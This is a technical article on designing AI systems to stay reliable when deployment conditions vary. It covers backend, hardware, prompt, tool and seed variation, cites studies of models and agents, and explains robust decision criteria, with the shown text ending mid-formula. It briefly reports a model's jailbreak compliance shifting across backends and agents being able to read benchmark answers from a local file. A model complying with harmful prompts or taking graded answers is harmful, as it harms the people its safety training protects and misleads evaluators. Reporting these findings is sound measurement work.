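# Designing AI systems to perform reliably when deployment conditions vary

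## What varies between testing and use, and what robust design means

Robust design means choosing a system's settings so that it keeps working acceptably when conditions in use differ from those in testing. Engineers first developed it for manufactured goods and control systems. AI developers face the same problem because they tune and test a model on particular chips, software and requests, and other people then run it under their own conditions.

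Kimi K2, a language model from Moonshot AI, is a well-documented case. Moonshot publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. It also offers a test of 4,000 requests that checks whether the model calls software tools correctly. On Moonshot's own service, the model made 1,286 tool calls, all valid. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports a count of 218 for the published model running on vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models.

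The failures came from vLLM and Moonshot's files rather than the model's weights. vLLM left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of beginning a proper reply. For security, vLLM passes on only the options that a model's files explicitly declare, and Moonshot's files had not declared the one that adds the marker. vLLM also turned empty messages into lists, and the prompt template then printed the list's raw code into the text. vLLM's parser rejected any identifier that departed from Moonshot's format, so some valid calls were lost. After Moonshot corrected its files, the count rose to about 1,000 (the post gives 971 in its text and 1,007 in its table). Part of the remaining gap came from calls to tools that the request had not offered, which Moonshot's service blocks with a component that vLLM lacked. Kimi's *Rebuilding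 the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot's account of its checking tools, describes such differences between its own service and third-party ones as widespread.

### How a language model is trained and run

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Its weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and a "7B" model has about seven billion of them. The developer normally freezes the weights when training ends.

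The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones on a set of examples. Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the loss on one token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if *p* was one half and 4.6 if *p* was one in a hundred, so lower is better.

Training searches for weights that make the loss small. The training program starts from random weights. It runs some examples through the network, works out whether to raise or lower each weight to reduce the loss, changes every weight slightly in that direction, and repeats these steps many thousands of times. The learning rate sets the size of the changes.

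A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token. The serving program picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random, usually after discarding the improbable ones. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes keeping only the top tokens that together reach a probability of 0.99 or 0.999. Each choice depends on all the earlier ones, so changing one token near the start can lead to a quite different answer.

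### Settings, noise factors and the range a design must cover

A *setting* is anything the designer chooses and then fixes, such as a learning rate, a numerical precision or a prompt template. Quality engineers call it a control factor. A *noise factor* is a condition that varies during use, when the designer does not control it. The statistics-software company Minitab gives the example of printer paper, which is a noise factor for a printer manufacturer. The designer can usually still vary a noise factor deliberately in tests. *Observation-Driven Configuration of Complex Software Systems* (2010) gives the example of a database. Its engineers cannot control how many read and write requests clients send, but they can test the database under several workloads.

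The same factor can be a setting for one designer and noise for another. The *inference backend*, the software that runs a trained model, is a setting for a company that chooses vLLM for its own servers. It is a noise factor for Moonshot, which cannot control where others run its published weights.

The *nominal condition* is the single set of conditions under which someone tuned or first tested the system. For Kimi K2, that is Moonshot's own service. A *tolerance* is the range within which a noise factor or a component may vary, such as five per cent either side of a resistor's rated value. The *uncertainty set* is all the conditions that the design should withstand. It can be a short list, such as twelve hardware and batch-size configurations. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on that many, using two types of GPU (the chip that runs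 most AI models), two or four GPUs at a time, and three batch sizes. The set can also be a continuous range, or a collection of probability distributions, such as every mix of users in which at most half write in English.

Let *x* stand for the settings, θ for the noise factors and *f*(*x*, θ) for performance. Ordinary tuning chooses the *x* that maximizes *f*(*x*, θ₀), where θ₀ is the nominal condition. Robust design considers *f*(*x*, θ) across the uncertainty set. Suppose one prompt template scores 90 on the developer's backend and 60 on another, while a second template scores 87 and 84 respectively. Ordinary tuning picks the first template, but anyone unsure where the model will run should probably pick the second.

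The terms "control factor" and "noise factor" come from quality engineering. Genichi Taguchi, a Japanese engineer, developed experimental designs around them in the 1950s, according to MathWorks' *Taguchi Designs*. Robust control, the design of feedback controllers that tolerate errors in the model of the controlled system, developed from the late 1970s, when control engineers grew dissatisfied with methods that computed an optimal controller by assuming the model was exact. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, call that shift "a revolution in thought". Operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocation, contributed robust optimisation, which looks for plans that stay workable for every member of an uncertainty set. These traditions overlap a good deal. For example, *Targeted Variance Reduction* (2024) treats the robust optimisation problem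 of getting the best average result under random noise as a special case of Taguchi's problem.

### Five kinds of noise factor

The noise factors of AI systems fall into five kinds: hardware and arithmetic, serving software, requests and instructions, tools and environment, and training randomness.

Hardware can affect a model's answers because computers store each number with a limited number of binary digits. The resulting rounding means that a sum can depend on the order of addition. Yuan and colleagues add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in two different orders. The results agree in a 32-bit format but differ in the last digit in BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, and the order depends on the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size (how many requests the server processes together). *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across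 GPU Architectures* (2026) cites work by He and Thinking Machines Lab that attributes the variation to batch size in particular. A user's answer may therefore depend on how busy the server is.

The rounding errors are tiny, but they can change which token ranks first when two are almost tied. In one run that Yuan and colleagues examine, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%. In another run of the same model on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore chose "know" in the first run and "have" in the second, and the two answers differed from that word on.

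Serving backends round numbers differently because each has its own arithmetic routines, and they also have defaults that users may never notice. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) counted 200 programs and services that run language models. One of them, Ollama, penalises repeated tokens by default, which damaged the step-by-step reasoning of some models. With the same weights, hardware and decoding parameters, changing the backend moved scores by up to 16.6 percentage points. Users also misuse decoding parameters, such as the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. Moonshot found that this misuse caused a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores people reported to it.

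Requests vary because people word things differently. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan". An agent, which is a language model that acts through software tools, is not much use to a company if it handles only one of these, since customers may use either. The conversation before a request also varies. When Kimi K2's history contained a tool call from another system, with an identifier in an unfamiliar format, the model was liable to copy that format in its next call.

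Tools and surroundings also change. A tool may time out or return a malformed response. It may also change in ways that should be harmless, such as a database listing its fields in a new order, a date arriving in another format, or a parameter getting a new name. Machines in the physical world face heat, vibration and failing sensors. Rabanser and colleagues note that this is why US aviation rules require sensor tests at extreme temperatures and under turbulence.

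Training randomness comes from the random seed, a number that fixes the network's starting weights and the order of its training data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports five runs of a 300-million-weight model for each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights did, and 0.0072 when only the order did. Either source alone produced nearly the whole spread. That spread is small, but benchmark scores can vary much more than the loss. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found large differences in accuracy across seeds for models of 1.3 billion weights, even with the data fixed. Larger models seem to be less sensitive to the seed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) compared models that differed only in seed and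 found that the predictions of larger models converged again late in training, while those of smaller models never did.

Although a developer can fix the random seed, it is safer to treat it as noise than as a setting, because there is little reason to expect a seed that gives good results to keep doing so after the data or code changes. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) uses the spread across seeds as a "noise floor" for comparing training recipes, so a gap between two recipes means little unless it exceeds the gap between two runs of the same recipe. In that project, the variation between training runs was about twice as large as the error bar researchers usually quote.

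### Attacks, and variation that nobody modelled

All five kinds are natural variation. People who reorder a database's fields, for example, aren't trying to make an agent fail. Rabanser and colleagues also measure agents under natural variation and incidental faults and leave out attacks. A designer can at least try to estimate how often natural conditions occur, and a very rare bad combination may deserve little weight. But an attacker searches for that combination and then uses it every time, so a system could pass a thousand random rewordings and still fail on one sentence written to break it.

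A software change made without hostile intent can weaken a model's defences against attackers. Pape and colleagues found that changing the backend shifted one model's vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training, by 8.9 percentage points.

*Unmodelled variation* is variation in use that lies outside the uncertainty set or noise model behind the design. Even a careful developer can miss it, as Anthropic did in August and September 2025. The company serves its Claude models on three families of chip (Amazon's Trainium, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs) and holds all of them to strict standards of equivalence. It had therefore planned for differences between chips, but not for a fault in the compiler, the program that translates a model's code into instructions for the TPU. The fault could remove the most probable token from the list of candidates,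 but only at certain batch sizes and in certain model configurations, and its appearance also depended on factors such as whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic exposed the fault when it removed an older workaround that had accidentally masked it. In the same weeks, a separate routing error sent some requests to servers configured for much longer texts. This error affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first, and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how the company distributed its traffic.

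Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the degradation, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. More tests would have helped, and the company has added some, but no test programme can cover everything. Taguchi held that nobody can draw a random sample of future conditions. Engineers therefore have to choose test conditions by judgement, and any claim that a system is robust depends on how well they choose.

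### What a designer can do about a noise factor

A designer can respond in three ways: make the system less sensitive to the noise factor, use feedback to correct the resulting errors, or reduce the variation at its source.

Moonshot made its prompt template less sensitive by having it accept an empty message as either plain text or a list, so it no longer matters which the backend supplies. This approach works only where the setting and the noise factor interact, meaning that the noise does more damage under some settings than under others. If *f*(*x*, θ) were *g*(*x*) + *h*(θ), every setting would lose the same amount and no choice of *x* would help. *Observation-Driven Configuration of Complex Software Systems* also warns that the setting whose performance varies least may not perform best.

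Feedback means measuring the result during operation and acting on the error, as a thermostat does. An agent uses feedback when it retries a timed-out call or switches to another tool. Feedback can work even if the designer did not foresee the cause of the error, but the error must be detectable. A fluent answer that is slightly worse than usual is harder to detect than a timeout. For example, users began to report poor answers from Claude in early August 2025, but Anthropic at first could not tell these reports from the usual complaints and opened its investigation late in the month.

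Moonshot also reduces the variation itself. Its own service renames every old tool-call identifier to the standard format before the text reaches the model, and it enforces a fixed temperature in "thinking" mode. Anthropic replaced the approximate search for the most probable tokens with an exact one and moved some further operations to 32-bit arithmetic, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

In Taguchi's scheme, the designer tightens tolerances last. ReliaSoft's *Experiment Design and Analysis Reference* explains that this step raises costs and is necessary only if the choice of settings has not achieved the required quality. That order suits factories, where a more precise component adds to the cost of every unit, but it only partly suits AI. Correcting a template takes an engineer's time once and every later copy is free, so there is no reason to leave it until last. Higher-precision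 arithmetic is more like the precise component, because the operator pays for it with every token.

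## How much deployed models and agents vary

### The same weights on different software

Researchers can isolate the effect of an inference backend quite well because they can hold everything else fixed. Pape and colleagues ran five open-weight models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama. For reference, they also ran each model on Hugging Face's transformers, a general-purpose library that is usually slower. They kept the weights, prompts, 16-bit number format and GPU the same, used greedy decoding, had each backend handle one request at a time, and averaged every score over twelve seeds.

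The tests used four benchmarks: GSM8K (1,319 school maths problems), GPQA Diamond (198 difficult science questions), SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming). The 16.6-point gap came from GSM8K, where DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, a small model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 78.47% on the transformers backend and 61.87% on Ollama. Llama 3.1 8B also lost about ten points on Ollama. Both gaps were larger than usual. Across all 20 model-benchmark pairings, the median gap between the best and worst backend was about 3.3 points, and seven gaps were one point or less.

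More answers change than the difference in scores shows. The DeepSeek model's answers differed between Ollama and transformers on 27.37% of the GSM8K problems, or more than 360. Some answers went from right to wrong, but others can go from wrong to right or from one wrong answer to another, which doesn't lower the score. On GPQA, the same model's outputs were on average over 9,000 tokens shorter on Ollama than on transformers.

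Most of the 16.6-point gap seems to come from two Ollama defaults. Ollama added a beginning-of-text marker to prompts that the researchers had already formatted. Removing it raised the GSM8K score by 7.35 points for the DeepSeek model and 8.34 for Llama. Switching off Ollama's penalty on repeated tokens raised the DeepSeek model's score by 11.67 points. Pape and colleagues tested each change alone, and the two DeepSeek gains add up to more than the whole gap, so they probably overlap. LMDeploy also added the marker for the DeepSeek model, and removing it raised the score by 4.70 points. With that correction, and excluding Ollama, all the GSM8K scores for this model lie between 78.24% and 78.47%.

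The differences on GPQA are harder to remove. Without Ollama, the DeepSeek model's scores still ranged from 31.31% to 35.86%, and removing LMDeploy's extra marker made no difference. The researchers also switched off individual speed optimisations on this benchmark. Disabling prefix caching, which reuses earlier work when prompts begin with the same text, raised this model's score by 3.54 points on Ollama and lowered it by 0.51 on llama.cpp. Changing how LMDeploy picks between exactly tied tokens lowered its score by 3.54 points. No optimisation helped or harmed consistently. A 3.54-point change is only seven of GPQA's 198 questions, and a different set of 198 could easily reverse its direction, so it would be a mistake to choose a backend on that basis.

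The choice of backend rarely changed how the models ranked. In 19 of 20 backend-benchmark pairs, the five models finished in the same order as on transformers. The exception was GPQA on LMDeploy, where the DeepSeek model beat Qwen3 4B by 35.86% to 35.35%, a difference of one question. Pape and colleagues point out that most of their models were already far apart in performance, so the result is reassuring only for someone choosing between models of clearly different ability.

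The 8.9-point shift in vulnerability to jailbreaks comes from the DeepSeek model, which complied with about half of the harmful prompts (51.8% on vLLM). Llama 3.1 8B, the only other model in that test, resisted nearly all of them on every backend. Perhaps the backend matters mainly when a model's defences are already weak, but two models are too few to establish that.

The GSM8K gap remained after a change of GPU (17.2 points on an NVIDIA L40) and after a switch from greedy decoding to sampling. The study doesn't cover models above 30 billion weights, commercial hosts, or servers under heavy traffic, and it tested only one version of each backend. Larger models might vary less, but the evidence is weak. The two 30-billion-weight models varied by less than half a point on GSM8K, where they scored above 90% and had little room to vary, but one varied by 5.3 points on GPQA. Hidden defaults can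 also affect large models.

Readers of published results usually can't correct for this variation. Pape and colleagues found that, of 2,257 papers that ran open models locally and released no code, only 36% named the backend.

### The same model from different hosts

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, so they never see the backend. In August 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis compared hosts of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. It ran the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, 32 times on each host with reasoning effort set to "high". The software developer Simon Willison collected the results, and the explanations that followed, on his blog.

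Willison (2025) reported in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* that six hosts had a median score of 93.3%. Parasail scored 90.0%, Groq 86.7%, Amazon 83.3% and Microsoft's Azure 80.0%. CompactifAI came last with 36.7%, but it sells heavily compressed versions of open models, so its customers were getting a different model.

Azure's problem was an old version of vLLM. Lucas Pickup of Microsoft explained that it ignored the reasoning-effort option and ran every request at "medium". The model therefore did less reasoning than the customer had asked for, and the replies carried no error message. After Microsoft fixed this, Azure's median rose to 93.3%. By 20 August Groq had also reached 93.3%, while Amazon had fallen to 80.0% and Google's Vertex service had joined the list at 83.3%. Willison had found no explanation for Amazon's result.

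The AIME has only 30 questions, so Azure's original deficit was four questions and Amazon's change between the two dates was one. The comparison covers only one model on one exam. Hosts differ in chips, precision and software, and an outsider can't tell which of these caused a difference in scores unless the host explains it, as Microsoft did. The figures are also more than a year old and had already changed within a week, so they don't show which host is best now.

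### Agents that face the same task again

Small differences have more chances to grow in an agent because it makes many model calls in a row. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released from March 2024 to May 2026, as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the agent succeeds if it leaves the database in the correct final state. The team kept only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

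*Outcome consistency* measures whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats an identical task. The researchers ran each task five times and calculated its success rate, *p*. The task's score is (2*p* − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. If *p* is 0.5, the task scores (1 − 1)² = 0, the lowest possible value. If *p* is 0.9, it scores (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64. An agent that always fails scores 1, as does one that always succeeds, because the score measures repeatability rather than ability.

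If one of five runs fails, *p* is 0.8 and the score is only 0.36. Five runs is also a small sample, so a task with a true success rate of one half would score 0.2 on average rather than 0, because chance makes some sets of five lopsided. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's results page, the preprint's consistency scores were too low because its formula gave zero to every task whose runs were not unanimous.

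Each of the three robustness measures is an agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. If accuracy falls from 80% to 72%, the ratio is 0.90.

- For *fault robustness*, they make tool calls fail at random, with timeouts, server errors and the like.
- For *environment robustness*, they change formats without changing the content. For example, "flight_number" becomes "flightNumber" and 14:00 becomes 2:00 PM.
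- For *prompt robustness*, they reword each task in five ways, with the typos, abbreviations and fragments that real users produce. GPT-4o wrote the rewordings.

The table gives the spread of Princeton's scores over the 15 agents, with both benchmarks combined.

| Measure | What changes | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | nothing | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Fault robustness | tool calls fail | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
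| Environment robustness | names and formats | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Prompt robustness | wording of the task | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

The consistency scores are not on the same scale as the ratios, but they show roughly how many tasks had mixed results. A task with mixed results across five runs loses either 0.64 or 0.96 of a point. An agent with the median score of 0.70 must therefore have had mixed results on roughly 31% to 47% of its tasks, and even the most consistent agent on about 14% to 20%. Results varied even though the researchers set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it and changed nothing between runs.

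More accurate agents were not always more consistent. The least accurate agent solved 16.7% of tasks but had the fifth-highest consistency, 0.80, largely because it failed so regularly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a problem, so their runs differ more. Over the 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. On GAIA, Princeton found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors.

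Rewording hurt performance more than faults or format changes did, which the researchers call counterintuitive. Most of the recent models handled it on τ-bench, but several lost considerable accuracy on GAIA. The researchers' explanation is that τ-bench allows few valid sequences of actions, whereas on GAIA a slight misreading can lead the agent to run a different web search, and the error then compounds.

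### Are agents really robust to faults?

The high fault scores partly reflect an easy test. Rabanser and colleagues inject a fault into 20% of calls, but in their published pseudocode, the testing software retries the call up to three times before returning anything to the agent. The retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, so an error would reach the agent on only about 2% of calls.

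*Claw-Eval* (2026) describes a harsher test, in which simulated services fail on up to 60% of calls by returning an error message or responding two to four seconds late. The researchers ran each task three times. As the failure rate rose from zero to 60%, the share of tasks that succeeded at least once hardly changed, but the share that succeeded all three times fell sharply. Claude Opus 4.6 held up best, completing 56.5% of tasks in all three runs at the 60% failure rate. A good score without faults did not guarantee resilience, since Gemini 3.1 Pro started higher than GLM-5-Turbo but its score fell nearly twice as much.

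*Claw-Eval* interprets this as a loss of consistency rather than of peak ability, but any moderate fall in the success rate would produce a similar pattern. An agent that succeeds on 90% of independent runs will succeed at least once in three runs on 99.9% of tasks, and all three times on 72.9%. At a success rate of 80%, these figures fall to 99.2% and 51.2%. The practical conclusion is the same under either interpretation, because a customer usually gets only one run.

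An agent's score on a fault-injection test depends partly on whether the simulated environment gives it a chance to catch the error. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that after an injected error, later tool calls may give the agent the correct information, give it too late, or never give it. Two agents can therefore get the same result on the same fault even though only one of them could have noticed the error.

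Princeton's results have further limits. The team used one scaffold (the program that connects a model to its tools) for each benchmark, and says that others could give quite different profiles. On τ-bench, each task accounts for nearly four percentage points of accuracy. The test software also needed repairs. Before the final version, agents could get GAIA's answers in three ways, including from a file in their own working directory, and a missing component made them fail every task with an Excel file. The newest model tested dates from May 2026, and Princeton had not yet evaluated Claude Opus 4.8. The slow improvement up to that point is a reason to test later models, but it doesn't show how they will score.

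### Wording, format and the scoring of answers

Sensitivity to wording is the most disputed of these findings. In 2024 Sclar and colleagues reported that changes in spacing, separators and capital letters could change some models' accuracy by up to 76 points. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites this result and a comparison of plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML prompts, in which format affected GPT-4, but less than GPT-3.5.

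Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from how researchers score the answers. One common method takes whichever listed option the model gives the highest probability, instead of scoring a written answer. Another searches the output for a fixed pattern, so it can mark a correct answer wrong because the model phrased it differently. A new template may change only the form of the answer, which these methods then record as a drop in accuracy.

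To test this, they ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. They scored the answers with the usual methods where these existed, and also with a judge, a second language model that sees the question, the correct answer and the response. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science benchmark, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the judge, which is impossible with that standard deviation and 12 templates. A range of 1.7 would fit.)

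The scorer doesn't have to be a judge model, but it does need to recognise correct answers in unexpected forms. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based scorer that recognises equivalent expressions gave results about as steady as the judge's. Judge models may themselves be sensitive to prompts, and *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) offers a benchmark for measuring this. However, Hua and colleagues got nearly the same results when they repeated their ARC-Challenge analysis with a different judge.

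Better scoring reduced the sensitivity to templates but did not eliminate it. Hua and colleagues calculated how well the model rankings agreed for each pair of templates, where 1 means the same order. For the four open models, average agreement on ARC-Challenge rose from 0.30 to 0.92 with the judge. On the harder GPQA questions, it rose from 0.15 to only 0.50, so the choice of template still affected the models' order considerably.

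Their human check supports the same conclusion. People marked the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. A model was either right every time or wrong every time on 73% of questions overall, ranging from 52% on GPQA to 88% on SimpleQA. On the remaining questions, about a quarter, at least one template changed whether the answer was correct. Hua and colleagues take these results as evidence that templates have minimal impact. That's fair for average accuracy, where gains and losses cancel out, but a user who asks one question in one way gets no benefit from the cancelling.

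*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) reports 140,000 answers from four models on seven tasks, using five "wrappers" meant to change only the output format. The prompts were padded to a fixed length so that length could not explain the differences. Much of the variation in accuracy was correlated with whether the scoring program could extract an answer, and some models were far more sensitive to the wrappers than others.

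*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) gives an example of such failures misleading researchers. An earlier study had told models to put their answer in a box and showed them a box containing the word "ANSWER" as the pattern. Some models copied that word instead of replacing it with their answer. On one set of problems, this and one other failure accounted for the entire improvement the earlier study credited to its new method.

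Whether a format error is a real failure or an artefact of scoring depends on who or what reads the output. A person can understand a correct answer in the wrong format, so marking it wrong underrates the model. But an agent's tool call fails if the receiving program can't parse it, as happened with some of Kimi K2's tool calls on vLLM. Developers should therefore score answers the way the deployed system will read them.

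Rewording hurt agents more on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to GAIA's open-ended tasks, and strict answer matching could also be part of the reason. GAIA accepts only an answer that matches the reference apart from minor formatting, whereas τ-bench checks the database. Measuring how much strict matching contributed would require rescoring the answers.

Studies of prompt sensitivity also differ in what they count as a variation. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) uses five variants of a multiple-choice prompt. One adds three worked examples and another tells the model to think step by step. Both give the model extra help, so the spread across the five doesn't measure sensitivity to wording alone.

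The evidence that better scoring makes models look steadier comes mostly from small models answering single questions. The open models in Hua and colleagues' study had seven to nine billion weights, and the commercial ones, such as GPT-4o-mini, were older and cheaper models. The study can't show how large reasoning models behave, or how agents behave when they must follow instructions over many steps. Its twelve templates may also have missed the wording that models handle worst. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites a test by Cao and colleagues in which even strong open models did substantially worse with their worst wording, and it was often impossible to predict which wording that would be.

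## Criteria for a robust choice: average, spread, tail and worst case

Hua and colleagues found that changing the prompt template can alter which questions a model gets right while leaving its average accuracy almost unchanged. Whether such a system counts as robust depends on how the designer combines results from different conditions. Designers mostly use one of five criteria, and these can lead to different choices from the same test results.

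An invented example shows how. A company must choose one of three prompt templates for an agent that its customers will run on four backends, each equally likely. The success rates, in per cent, are:

| Template | Backend 1 | Backend 2 | Backend 3 | Backend 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94 | 92 | 90 | 60 |
| B | 86 | 85 | 84 | 77 |
| C | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Let *z* be a condition, meaning one combination of values of the noise factors θ (here, one backend). Performance is *f*(*x*, *z*), and higher is better. Much of the literature measures loss or cost instead, so "min" and "max" are swapped in its formulas.

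### Average and spread

*Expected performance*, written E[*f*(*x*, *z*)], is the average over conditions, weighted by probability. It is 84 for A, 83 for B and 80 for C, so A is best by this criterion. A is the right choice if only the total matters. For example, if the company ran the agent itself and spread its requests evenly over the four backends, A would complete the most tasks.

The average is less useful to a customer who always uses backend 4. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski make a similar point about lotteries and pensions in *Robust Optimization*. Someone who plays a lottery every week enters hundreds of draws, so the odds roughly describe their results over a lifetime. A pension saver gets only one outcome, and good average returns are little help if that outcome is bad.

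Averaging over conditions is also different from testing under average conditions. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call the mistake of replacing an uncertain quantity with its mean the "flaw of averages". Suppose a server processes 10 requests at a time for half the day and 190 for the other half. A test with 100 at a time may reveal little about how the server performs in either period.

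The probabilities are usually estimates, and optimisation tends to favour choices that look better than they are because of errors in those estimates. If a developer tries fifty settings and keeps the one with the best measured average, that result is probably partly luck, and performance in use will probably be lower. Kuhn and colleagues note that different fields call this the optimizer's curse, optimization bias or overfitting.

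The second criterion, *mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation*, subtracts a penalty for spread:

E[*f*(*x*, *z*)] − *k* · SD[*f*(*x*, *z*)]

The standard deviation (SD), the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, is 13.9 for A, 3.5 for B and zero for C. The designer chooses *k*, the number of points of average performance worth giving up to reduce the SD by one point. A is the best choice if *k* is below 0.10, B if it is between 0.10 and 0.85, and C if it is higher. Taguchi's signal-to-noise ratio, which the next section explains, also turns performance under varying noise into a single score.

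This criterion penalises unusually high scores as well as unusually low ones. Suppose a fourth template, D, scored 80 on three backends and 100 on the last. D is never worse than C and is much better on one backend, so it is hard to think of a reason to prefer C. With *k* = 1, however, D gets 76.3 and C gets 80.

The problem disappears if performance follows a normal distribution, a symmetrical bell curve. The average of the worst tenth of cases is always about 1.75 standard deviations below the mean, so penalizing spread also penalizes bad results. But failures in AI systems are often lopsided. In Pape and colleagues' tests, for example, one backend performed far worse than the rest.

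### The average over the worst cases

*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average performance over the worst fraction α of cases. When α is one half, CVaR is 75 for A (the average of 90 and 60), 80.5 for B and 80 for C, so B is the best choice by this criterion.

The name comes from finance, where "value at risk" is the threshold at which the worst cases begin. The threshold doesn't measure how bad those cases are. If A's score on backend 4 fell from 60 to 20, the threshold for the worst half would not change, but the CVaR would fall from 75 to 55. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) cites this ability to measure dangers beyond the threshold as an advantage of CVaR. It also shows that for portfolios with normally distributed returns, the choice between CVaR, value at risk and variance makes no difference.

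Two years earlier, Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, had introduced a way to optimise CVaR and find the threshold at the same time. For performance rather than loss, the formula is:

CVaR_α(*x*) = max over η of { η − E[(η − *f*(*x*, *z*))⁺] / α }

Here η is a trial threshold, and the superscript plus means that a negative difference counts as zero. For template B, with a share of one half and η = 84, only backend 4 falls short of the threshold, by 7 points, so the average shortfall over the four backends is 1.75. Dividing by one half gives 3.5, and 84 − 3.5 is 80.5, as before. No other threshold gives a higher value. A computer can therefore search for the best *x* and η together, without first working out which cases belong to the tail. The calculation often reduces to linear programming, which is standard and fast. Rockafellar and Uryasev point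 out that the approach also works outside finance.

The share α sets where the CVaR falls between the average and the worst case. At 100% the CVaR is the ordinary mean, and in this example it equals the worst case at 25% or below. A ranks first only if the share is above 87.5%, and C ranks first only if it is below about 44%. Conventions for α vary, so readers need to check which one a source uses. In the notebook *stochastic risk measures*, for example, α = 0.9 means the average over the worst 10%.

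Estimates of tail performance are less reliable when the tail is a small share of the results, because they use less of the data. For example, the worst tenth of 200 test results is only 20.

### The worst case over an uncertainty set

*Worst-case optimisation* chooses the setting whose lowest performance over the uncertainty set *U* is highest:

max over *x* of min over *z* in *U* of *f*(*x*, *z*)

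The lowest scores are 60 for A, 77 for B and 80 for C, so C is best by the worst-case criterion. This criterion requires a list or range of possible conditions but not their probabilities, so it is useful when nobody knows how often each condition will occur, as with a newly published model.

*Robust Entropy Search for Safe Efficient Bayesian Optimization* (Weichert, Kister and colleagues, 2024) uses this criterion for engineering problems with noise factors such as temperature, air pressure and humidity.

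The shape of the set matters as well as its size. A box lets each noise factor take any value within its own tolerance, so every factor can be at its worst at once, at a corner of the box. An ellipsoid (a stretched ball) cuts off those corners. The NEOS Guide's *Robust Optimization* also lists polyhedral sets, which have flat sides, and "cardinality constrained" sets, which limit how many quantities can deviate.

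Ben-Tal and colleagues can often calculate the worst case exactly because they work with problems such as linear programs, whose formulas are known. A developer of a language model has no such formula for *f*, so has to test. If the set is a short list of backends, testing all of them gives the worst case, apart from sampling error. If the set is every reasonable wording of a request, the lowest score found is only an upper limit on the true worst case, because an untried wording may score lower.

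### The worst case over probabilities

*Distributionally robust optimisation* accepts that conditions have probabilities but assumes that the designer knows them only roughly. It chooses the setting whose expected performance is best under the least favourable distribution *Q* in a set 𝒫:

max over *x* of min over *Q* in 𝒫 of E_*Q*[*f*(*x*, *z*)]

Herbert Scarf pioneered the approach in 1958, according to Kuhn and colleagues, with the problem of a seller who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. The set of all distributions with a given mean and variance includes some very implausible ones. Designers with plenty of data therefore often use a "ball" instead, meaning all distributions within some distance of a reference distribution *P*, which usually comes from past data.

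A common way to measure the distance is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. For a finite list of conditions with reference probabilities *p*ᵢ and new probabilities *q*ᵢ, it is:

KL(*Q*, *P*) = Σ *q*ᵢ ln(*q*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

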